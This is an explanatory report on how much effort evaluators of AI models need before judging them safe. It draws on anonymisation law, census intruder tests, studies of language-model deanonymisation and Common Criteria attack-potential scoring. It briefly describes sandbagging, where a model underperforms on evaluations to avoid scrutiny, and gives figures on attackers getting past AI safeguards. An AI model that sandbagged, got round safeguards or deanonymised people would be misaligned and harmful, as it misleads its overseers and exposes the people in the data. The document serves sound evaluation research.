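# How hard an evaluator must try before declaring an AI model safe, and who decides

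## What a failed attempt to find danger shows

Before releasing a new AI model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Government institutes and outside organisations also run tests. The evaluator, or tester, typically gives the model tasks that resemble steps of an attack and counts how many it completes. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release the model. By April 2026 twelve developers had published safety policies. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that most of these policies work as if-then commitments, in which the developer adds certain protections or holds the model back if its measured ability crosses a set level.

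When a model completes a task, this proves that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists this first among the things evaluations are good for. A failed attempt shows much less. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt, the tool or the number of attempts that would have brought it out, in which case someone with more patience or money still might. The result therefore depends on the evaluator's effort as well as the model's ability, and a reader who doesn't know how hard the evaluator tried can't do much with it.

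### Zero out of twenty

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 20 hacking tasks, each requiring it to break into a small practice network and copy a file. The evaluator stops each attempt after one million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. The model completes none of the tasks. A second evaluator gives the same model the same tasks but allows 20 million tokens per attempt, and the model completes three.

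The second evaluator paid for inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. There were other methods to try. A model by itself only produces text, so an evaluator who wants it to act puts it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools such as a command line, some memory, and a loop in which it can take a step, look at the result and try again. An evaluator with enough access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples or tasks. Elicitation is work after training that tries to bring out the most a model can do. The elicitation budget is the time, staff, computing power, money and access that an evaluator has for this work. Under-elicitation means that a low score comes from too little or poor elicitation, not from a limit of the model.

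Elicitation can have a large effect on a model's score. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. In March 2026 AISI reported that each doubling of the token budget on its hacking tasks added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The score therefore depends on where the evaluator stops. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed that elicitation made a much larger difference on certain multi-step tasks than moving from one model version to another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding and concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

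Zero out of 20 is also weak evidence because 20 is a small number of attempts, whatever the budget. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 20, that chance stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 14 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence, the first evaluator can claim only that the success rate is below about 14 percent. Luck could explain the gap between the two evaluators. If the true rate were 7.5 percent on both budgets, a run of 20 tasks would produce zero successes about one time in five. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), applied such tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability rested on too few trials to support the policy claims that went with them.

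Running more trials reduces the effect of chance but does not fix under-elicitation. An evaluator could run 2,000 tasks at a million tokens each and learn precisely how often the model succeeds within that limit. An attacker who pays for 20 million tokens faces a different success rate, and one who can retry doesn't care much about the average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance, which takes many samples to measure, from the frontier of what an agent can do, which depends on its best case with enough resources to work around incidental failures.

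Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a failure is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that the evaluator's procedure brings out harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous shrink by the factor

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If a skilled team would succeed against a dangerous model nine times in ten and against an acceptable one only one time in ten, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it involves, because each prompt builds on the last. A fixed list of 520 prompts can provide much weaker evidence. If a dangerous model produces the harm once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a clean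 result multiplies the odds by 0.77, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. To estimate the chance that a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model (q₁), an evaluator has to try it on a model that certainly has the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost none report the resulting rate, so outsiders usually can't tell how much a failed attempt shows.

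An evaluator can also find no danger because the model is sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a model performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. If the model behaves differently under test, the detection rate the evaluator measured on a reference model overstates what the procedure can detect.

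*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, states that no test can yet establish that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency. It adds that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the same reasoning to developers' own tests, since a third party with a better scaffold, more compute or different intuitions about the model's strengths can exceed the developer's results.

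### Abilities and safeguards

The invented case did not account for refusals. A model sold to the public usually refuses to help with hacking, so the 0 out of 20 might have been 20 refusals, which would reveal little about whether the model can break into a network.

Evaluators run two kinds of test. A capability test measures the most a model can do. Refusals can hide some of that ability, so a developer can supply a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and other protections hold against someone trying to get past them, so the evaluator needs the product with all its protections switched on. A model may do badly on one test and well on the other. A very capable model with strong protections and a weak model with none can both be acceptable to release, so a report that gives a single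 reassuring number is hard to use if it doesn't say which test produced it.

Safeguard tests depend on effort just as capability tests do. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent (they probably aren't, since attackers learn), each would succeed about 7 percent of the time, and an evaluator who stopped after one attempt would see the safeguards hold about 93 times in 100. A large enough crowd can find a very large number of failures. Casper and colleagues cite a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products.

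The safeguard test is much less useful for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's parameters, or weights, run it privately and alter it, including by fine-tuning away its refusals. The developer can't monitor its use or recall it. The risk therefore depends on what the model can do after someone has tampered with it, so the argument that it is safe has to rest mostly on the capability test.

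### What an effort standard has to fix

An instruction to "test thoroughly" is too vague, because an evaluator can put in a lot of one kind of effort and very little of another. A usable standard must specify the time, skill, money and equipment, prior knowledge, and access of a reference attacker, meaning the attacker the test stands in for. Each of these can vary widely. Except in the last row, the extremes in the table below come from Zhang, who sorts potential attackers into tiers.

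| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 24 hours | More than six months |
| Skill with AI | Typing prompts into an existing interface | Altering weights directly, or inventing new methods |
| Money and equipment | Under $1,000 and consumer devices | Over $10 million and large facilities |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Access to the model | The public product, safeguards on | Helpful-only version, or the weights |

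Prior knowledge is separate from skill because someone can be very good with AI models and know no biology. Prior knowledge also changes what the test should look for, since a novice may depend on the model for steps that an expert finds routine, while the expert needs only a little extra help. Zhang's scheme has no row for access because it focuses on open-weight models, but when a model sits behind a company's servers, access determines which of the other resources an attacker can use. For example, someone who has only a chat window can't use their skill at fine-tuning. Zhang also adds a row for organisation, which ranges from a lone individual to an institution of a hundred people or more. For deciding how hard a tester should try, much of what an organisation contributes is more of the other resources, such as specialists and the stamina to carry on after a setback.

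An attacker can have a lot of some of the five and little of others. A small extremist cell, in Zhang's example, might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time, so a standard that ranks attackers from weak to strong on a single scale will misdescribe it. Hours, dollars and tokens are easy to count, but skill in writing prompts or building scaffolds is harder to measure. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then funding work on evaluations, still listed how to measure that human effort accurately among its open questions.

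Other fields have set effort standards for testers in three ways. Data protection regulators describe the attacker in words. UK guidance on anonymous data, for example, assumes a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent and determined. Evaluators working under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, use a points system to score the effort an attack needs. Some schemes fix the tester's hours in advance.

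### Two errors, and whose they are to weigh

An evaluator who makes too little effort can pass a dangerous model. People usually worry about this error, and nobody can correct it after an open-weight release. An evaluator who makes too much effort can make the opposite error and condemn a model for something no real attacker could do. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had the weights, half a year, a million dollars and a staff of professional hackers who gave the model hints whenever it got stuck. Three successes out of 20 under those conditions might reflect the staff's help more than the danger from a model that the public can reach only through a chat window.

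METR's *autonomy evals guide* has evaluators correct failures that they judge to be superficial, such as those that a little more elicitation would fix. The guide acknowledges that the result will understate the model's capabilities if evaluators miss some of these failures, and overstate them if evaluators correct a failure that reflected a real limit. METR aimed for a level of effort that a small experienced team could manage within a month, and described this as an attempt to balance safety against cost.

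The right balance depends on how bad each error would be. In Kaur's version of the calculation, L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release needlessly, and O₀ is the odds of danger before the test. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies those odds by 1/(L·O₀) or less. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a needless delay therefore needs the test to cut the odds of danger to 1:100. If a dangerous model would produce harm on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent, that takes 915 prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.01 percent and 0.005 percent, it takes more than 92,000.

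Somebody has to choose L, either directly or by choosing an amount of effort that implies it, because no test result supplies it. Several parties might make that choice. The developer knows the model best and bears the losses from delay. An outside evaluator has less at stake in the release, but often works with only the time and access the developer grants. A certifier can hold every product to the same method, and a regulator can set a minimum that binds all developers, including those that would rather not test. A court usually gets involved last, after the harm, and has to judge whether the effort was reasonable for people who did not yet know the outcome.

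## Describing the attacker in words: the tests for anonymous data

Long before anyone tested AI models for dangerous abilities, data protection regulators had to decide how hard an evaluator must try. Before a hospital publishes patient records or a statistics office publishes census tables, it must judge whether a reader could identify the people in them. If nobody is reasonably likely to manage it, the data are anonymous and data protection law does not apply. Otherwise they are personal data, and the holder needs a lawful reason to release them.

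Removing the names from a dataset does not always make it anonymous. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers, which it considered anonymous. Researchers identified some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. An attacker with unlimited time and access to every other database could probably identify the people in most detailed records, while removing the names would be enough to stop someone who only glanced at the spreadsheet. The law therefore has to describe an attacker somewhere between these two.

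The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out its test for anonymous data in Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before its binding articles. The UK kept the wording after leaving the EU. A data holder must take account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the holder or anyone else. To judge what is reasonably likely, the holder looks at objective factors such as cost, time, available technology and how technology is developing. Recital 26 gives no figure for any of these factors.

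### The motivated intruder

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), restates the recital's test in terms of a hypothetical person. Under *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, part of the ICO's March 2025 guidance, a data holder must ask whether a "motivated intruder", who is reasonably competent and determined to identify someone in the data, would be likely to succeed. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and can investigate, for instance by questioning people who may know more or advertising for them to come forward. The ICO's list of likely sources includes church records, the electoral roll, social media and AI chatbots. The intruder could be a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner, or a researcher who wants to show that the anonymisation is weak.

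How skilled an intruder the data holder must consider depends on what the data are worth to the intruder. For financial data, confidential files and other valuable material, the ICO tells holders to consider intruders who have specialist knowledge or equipment, and even those who commit crimes. This is a stronger attacker than the ICO used to describe, although Recital 26 has not changed. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) summarises the ICO's 2012 code, in which the intruder started with no prior knowledge and had no specialist hacking skills or equipment. 5 Essex Chambers' *De-anonymisation* (2021) still described someone with the ordinary tools of daily life and no "penchant for burglary or surveillance".

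Data holders can ignore a purely hypothetical chance of identification, as well as educated guesses, even correct ones. In the ICO's example, a bike-sharing company publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled, and someone guesses that an acquaintance who rides a lot must account for one of the high totals. Many bikes have similar totals, so the guess reveals nothing with certainty. Doctors and financial advisers who already know the person usually don't count as motivated intruders, because they have a professional duty of confidentiality, but a holder should consider whether one of them might break the rules for money. Relatives and colleagues do count if there is a reasonable basis for thinking they have the relevant knowledge.

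The ICO names the intruder's time and money as factors, but leaves the holder to decide how much of each to assume. The guidance is not binding. According to the ICO's *About this guidance* (2025), a holder faces no penalty for departing from the recommendations but must then find another way to comply with the law, and the ICO will take the guidance into account when it investigates. The ICO is reviewing the text on identifiability because Parliament passed a new data law in June 2025.

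### How judges moved the line

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when federal government websites stored the internet addresses of their visitors. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only a visitor's internet provider could link an address to a name. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the address was personal data in the website operator's hands if the operator had a legal way to obtain the provider's information. German law appeared to offer one, since an operator could go to the authorities after a cyberattack. The Court added that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

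The attacker in *Breyer* can get help from the state but obeys the law, whereas the ICO's intruder may break the law if the data are valuable enough. The ICO treats a legal ban as one factor among several. This difference matters a lot for anyone who borrows the test for another field, because someone who wants to build a weapon, for example, has already decided to ignore the law.

Judges in the UK have also disagreed with the regulator about the role of probability. In *NHS Business Services Authority v Information Commissioner and Spivack* (2021), Judge Jacobs of the Upper Tribunal interpreted the UK's statutory definition of personal data. According to 5 Essex Chambers, he held that the test is yes-or-no, and that it doesn't matter how remote the chance of identification is. Likelihood matters in deciding what information a motivated intruder would use. After that, the question is whether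 anyone can identify an actual person with that information. A public body therefore can't withhold a small table merely because identification is conceivable, or release one merely because few people would manage to identify someone.

The ICO's later guidance is hard to reconcile with this. In it, the ICO tells holders to reduce the likelihood of identification until it is "sufficiently remote", and describes a spectrum with a blurred band in the middle. The barristers pointed out during the consultation on the draft that guidance cannot change the law. A careful data holder in the UK therefore has two accounts of the same test to work from.

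In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice decided whose ability to identify people counts. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key to the codes. The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no reasonable way to find out who wrote a comment, the comment may be anonymous for the recipient while remaining personal data for the agency. The agency still had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who might receive them.

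The same file can therefore pass against one attacker and fail against another, and which attacker matters depends on how the holder releases it. A holder who gives data to one company under contract can consider mainly what that company could do, while one who publishes it has to consider everyone. The ICO asks for very robust anonymisation before publication because published data, like an open-weight model, is almost impossible to take back.

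The European Commission tried to write a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change was part of a package, described in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital rules. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was itself reasonably likely to use. Member states didn't accept the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The existing definition was still the law when the Council began negotiating with the European Parliament, whose members had proposed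 over 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb.

### An expert's signature, and a model that contains data

The United States gives the first decision on health data to a specialist. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital or insurer can treat records as de-identified if a person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the records and other reasonably available information. The rule sets no number for "very small" and requires no particular degree or licence. It describes the attacker about as vaguely as Recital 26 does, but it adds a named person who must decide before the release and document the methods and results.

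HIPAA also offers a method that does not require describing an attacker. The data holder can remove 18 listed types of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. This method is far more predictable, and how well it protects people depends on whether the list covers the details that could identify them.

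In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the words of Recital 26 to AI models. A model trained on text about people can sometimes reproduce parts of that text, so a regulator may have to decide whether the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024 the Board advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that a user could obtain it through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must again consider all the means reasonably likely to be used.

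This is similar to the problem an evaluator faces with dangerous capabilities. A developer attacks its own model, recovers no personal data, and offers the failure as evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board told regulators to examine which known attacks the developer had tried and how thoroughly it had tested. It also accepted that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, and a model that only a company's employees can access. If the developer's documents don't show that its measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. But the Board did not say how many queries or weeks of attempts would be enough.

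### Eighteen people and a census

A data holder that only describes an attacker in words may have no evidence to show a court. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the UK Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld figures below its threshold of ten. In 2011 the High Court decided that these figures were not personal data. Tudor and colleagues think a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify a woman from them. The ICO cited the case a year later when it recommended intruder testing.

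Tudor and colleagues worked at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which was about to publish tables from the 2011 census of England and Wales. The ONS had swapped a small share of households between areas, so that a reader who found a single person in a cell could not be sure that the person really lived there. To test how well this protection worked, the team recruited 18 people to attack draft tables for their own areas. Secrecy rules required the intruders to come from inside the organisation. They ranged from administrative officers to directors, with one outside contractor, and all had excellent computer skills.

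The team had to make a concrete choice for every vague term. The table compares those choices with the ICO's current guidance, which came later but leaves the same gaps.

| | ICO guidance, 2025 | Census test by Tudor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A factor, with no figure | About three and a half hours |
| Money | A factor, with no figure | Up to £50 in expenses |
| Skill | Reasonably competent; specialist if the data are valuable | Able to read census tables and search the web; two of 18 had significant experience in disclosure control |
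| Prior knowledge | Depends on the intruder's relationship to the person | Their own household, family and neighbours |
| Access | Depends on how the holder releases the data | 89 of the riskiest tables, and a laptop with open internet access |

The intruders made more than 50 claims to have found somebody, though two intruders made none. About 45 percent of the claims were correct, based on the shares the team published. Intruders were more accurate about the people they knew best, with 61 percent of claims about their own household or family correct, compared with 36 percent for neighbours. Only one claim started from public information about a stranger, and it was wrong. Some intruders misidentified themselves, often because they had forgotten what they had written on the census form.

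Whether this was a pass depends on how one reads another vague phrase, the census policy's requirement of "sufficient uncertainty". The team took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims should be wrong, and overall most were. But the team also said that a court would take confident claims most seriously, and 67 percent of the claims that intruders made with 60 to 79 percent confidence were correct. Above 80 percent confidence, the figure fell to 47 percent. There were so few claims that the difference between the bands may be chance, and we can't learn much about any one band from the test. The ONS used the results to decide which tables to review before publication.

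A decade later, intruders' confidence was still a poor guide to whether they were right. According to the ONS's *Overview of statistical disclosure control*, intruders in the tests of its plans for the 2021 census were on average 74 percent confident in their claims, although they knew the ONS had altered the tables. The ONS counts misplaced confidence as a harm in its own right, since people who wrongly believe they have found a neighbour's religion in a table may stop trusting the census.

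### When the intruder has a language model

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work. Li used a language model with web search to link six of the 24 to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, so the match identified the interviewee.

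In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on people whose identities they could check. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. Their system correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), and when it gave a name, it was right nine times in ten. Running it cost between $1 and $4 per profile. The researchers also tried the system on 33 scientists from Anthropic's interviews and judged that it correctly named nine, though they had no list of true names to check against.

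Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, worked around the missing list by generating 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They tried 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five each named 47 to 48 percent of the interviewees, in an average of 41 to 258 seconds, and two of these used open-weight models. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28 percent without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

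These are much better odds than the census intruders had, but the tasks were easier. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide. Wen and Li drew only on people with a public presence, and warn against reading their figures as an estimate for the population. When they examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. A census table also contains far less about a person than an hour's conversation does. None of these studies showed that a language model can find strangers in the tables where the ONS's staff failed.

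For detailed text about people who can be found online, though, identification by language model now seems to count as "reasonably likely". Cost and time are the first two factors in Recital 26, and both have fallen sharply. The ONS allowed its intruders £50 and three and a half hours. At Li's rates, that money would pay for more than 100 attempts, and that time would be enough for about 50, one after another. The ICO already includes chatbots among the intruder's obvious tools, and tells holders to give more weight to a method as it becomes cheaper and more feasible.

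Low cost also weakens the old argument that dull data is unlikely to attract an intruder. The ICO asks holders to consider how likely it is that anyone would want to identify the people concerned. When each attempt took an investigator hours, few people would have bothered with an interview about office software. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly pick up clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the difference is the cost. An intruder who can try every record for a few hundred dollars doesn't need a reason to pick any one of them. The 43 possible matches therefore matter more for a public release than the 3.4 percent.

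Under UK law, a correct name counts only if it is more than an educated guess, and the models do fairly well on this too. Wen and Li asked each model to rate its own confidence. For the six strongest combinations, 89 to 97 percent of the names given with high confidence were correct. The census intruders were right less than half the time when they felt surest. The comparison is rough because the ONS had planted false trails, but it suggests a modern intruder can know which of their answers to trust.

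Masking identifiers, the usual defence, did not help much. Wen and Li took 143 of the artificial interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, and used a common software tool to mask names and other standard categories of identifier. At least one model still did so in 85 percent of them. A person's role, project and dates can identify them even when no single phrase looks like an identifier, so removing a list of identifiers, as HIPAA allows, may not be enough to anonymise free text. Instructing the models not to identify anyone worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 percent, but an intruder with an open-weight model has no reason to give that instruction.

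### Who decides, and what the words leave open

The data holder first decides whether its data is anonymous. It can play the intruder itself, hire specialists, or do both, and the ICO requires it to document and justify its conclusion. Under HIPAA the holder needs an expert's determination, but it can choose the expert. A regulator or tribunal usually reviews the decision only if somebody complains or appeals, and by then the data may be public. The ICO and the tribunal that hears information rights appeals both apply the motivated intruder test, so the holder is in effect predicting how they would apply it later.

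Often nobody reviews the decision. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the interviews and suggested that it withdraw them, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Consent can justify releasing interviews without making them anonymous, so Anthropic's reply did not settle whether these were.

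The main advantage of a verbal standard is that it can still apply as technology changes. Recital 26 did not need amending when chatbots gained web search, and the same few sentences cover crime maps, bank records and AI models. A fixed budget of hours or dollars would have needed revision several times by now. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, a small model from April 2025 with web search identified 42 percent of the people, and a model from July 2026, set to reason at length, identified 95 percent. Under a verbal standard, a data holder can also require a more demanding test when a mistake would do more harm.

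Describing the attacker in words leaves the data holder unsure whether its data counts as anonymous. The Department of Health thought it was being careful and lost in court. Tudor and colleagues, who found the ICO's description "open to interpretation", assumed the worst case they thought reasonable, but another office could have assumed an intruder with two days and £500 and defended that equally well. A sound decision also doesn't stay sound, because intruders improve after the release and the data can't be recalled. The ICO tells holders to reassess when new attacks appear, which helps with later releases but does little to protect data that is already out.

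Some of this uncertainty would remain under any standard, since nobody knows what attackers will be able to do in five years. The rest comes from not putting figures on the attacker's time, money and skill. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise gives no figures when it requires developers to match the efforts of "misuse actors". Common Criteria evaluators, by contrast, score each kind of effort and call the total the attack potential.

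## Scoring the attack in points: Common Criteria certification

Common Criteria covers products such as smartcards, passport chips and operating systems. A company that wants a certificate states what its product protects and how capable an attacker it should withstand. A laboratory then tries to break the product. If an attack works, the laboratory scores how much effort it took, and the product fails if the score is too low.

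The scoring rules are in an annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). An evaluator scores five factors and adds up the points to get the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 beyond that |
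| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware and how to devise new attacks. Knowledge means information about the particular product. That information is restricted if the developer shares it with other companies only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it.

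The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs the product and how many copies the attack uses. Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least 100 copies. Sometimes an attacker can't get enough access, for example because the key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks. The evaluator then treats the product as safe from that attack. An attacker can acquire specialised equipment, such as tools for analysing a chip's power consumption, without undue effort. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

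These factors are close to the five kinds of effort that a standard for AI evaluators has to specify. Money counts only through the equipment it buys, so an expert's salary adds nothing to the score. Motivation earns no points either, although the UK's data protection test is named after it. Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential but describes it as hard to quantify, partly because the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when the company decides how strong an attacker to plan for, because a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary skills and equipment.

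### From points to a verdict

Suppose one expert at a laboratory takes a month to extract a secret key from a smartcard, using specialised equipment and documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. The attack requires access to a few cards for less than a day. It scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 4 for equipment, for a total of 18.

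Whether 18 is enough depends on the level of vulnerability analysis the product claims to meet. The levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Points for the attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

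At 18 points the card passes AVA_VAN.3 and fails AVA_VAN.4. Each band is named for the potential an attacker needs to break the product, so a product broken by an attack rated High has resisted only Moderate attackers. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to High attackers, so its pass mark is 25. A single successful attack that scores below the pass mark fails the product, however many other attacks it withstood.

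A small change in one factor can reverse the verdict. If the expert had needed five weeks instead of a month, time would score 7 and the total would be 21, enough for AVA_VAN.4. Evaluators can choose an intermediate value near a boundary, which makes the jump smaller but leaves more to their judgement. If the developer had restricted the documents to particular teams, knowledge would score 7 instead of 3 and the total would be 22. A manufacturer can therefore raise an attack's score by keeping the design secret, without improving the design. Common Criteria acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

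One of the methodology's examples doesn't quite match its table. Users of a system choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no sequences such as 4567. If they choose only four digits, there are 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try about one a minute without locking the terminal, and needs about 42 hours on average. The methodology scores this attack at 1, for a layman with easy access and standard equipment. But the table gives 1 point for an attack that takes between a day and a week, and another for easy access, so the total should be 2. Either score is far too low for the system to pass, but a one-point error near a boundary would change the result.

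The level also determines how the laboratory looks for flaws. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, evaluators need to know about flaws reported in sources such as security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 up, they must also search conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3 they follow up anything that looks suspicious in the design documents, and at the top two levels they plan in advance which evidence to examine and how.

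The points measure the effort behind an attack that somebody has found, so a laboratory that finds no attack has nothing to score. Neither the points nor the levels specify how long the laboratory must keep looking.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general table has one figure for elapsed time, which covers both finding an attack and carrying it out. This can be misleading, because a second attacker may be able to follow the first one's instructions. Smartcard evaluators therefore use separate tables, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They score each factor once for identification (finding and demonstrating the attack) and again for exploitation (repeating it on another card), then add the two scores. They assume the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything.

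More than a month of work scores 5 points for finding an attack and 8 for repeating it. Needing an expert scores 5 and 4 respectively, and needing specialised equipment scores 3 and 4. The number of cards the attacker needs replaces the window of opportunity as a factor. Equipment is classed roughly by price, with anything up to €10,000 counted as standard, anything from there to €200,000 as specialised, and anything above that as bespoke. The pass mark for AVA_VAN.5 is 31 points instead of 25. If the first attacker recovers a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack scores no points, because the instructions can include the key.

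Many attacks on AI safeguards work in a similar way. An expert might spend weeks finding a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, and a novice could then copy it in seconds. An evaluator who reported only the expert's time would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Smartcard evaluators also have rules for using help that an attacker would not have, such as special test chips that can save months of work. An "open sample" is a chip on which the evaluator can run their own software or switch off some protections. A "sample with known secrets" contains a key the evaluator knows, so they can check whether a partly recovered key is correct and estimate how long recovering the rest would take.

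An evaluator who uses such a sample makes two calculations. The first estimates the effort an attacker would need without the sample. The second scores what the evaluator did and adds points for the difficulty of obtaining the sample. Those points range from 0 if anyone can get one to 9 if the developer never lets it leave its premises. Normally the lower total counts. The evaluator can disregard an attack that would be impractical without the sample, provided the sample is not public and the developer formally states that users in the field have no access to the function it exposes.

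AI evaluators who work with a helpful-only model have the same problem, since most attackers don't have access to such a model. The smartcard rules let an evaluator use privileged access to search quickly and then account for how hard an attacker would find it to get the same advantage. ENISA applies similar reasoning to the laboratory's own skills. A laboratory that has attacked many similar chips may have developed its own procedures, but it must score the attack as if outsiders were carrying it out.

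### Who decides each part

A certificate from BSI (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, shows how the parties divide the work. The German chipmaker Infineon holds the certificate, which covers a family of smartcard chips. The laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik tested the chips at AVA_VAN.5, and BSI certified them on 27 April 2026 for five years.

The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, chooses the level unless a protection profile has already set it. A protection profile is a shared list of requirements for one type of product, such as smartcard chips. The laboratory chooses its attacks with the certification body's agreement and must consider at least those in a common catalogue. It explains its scores in a report, which the developer can challenge. If the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

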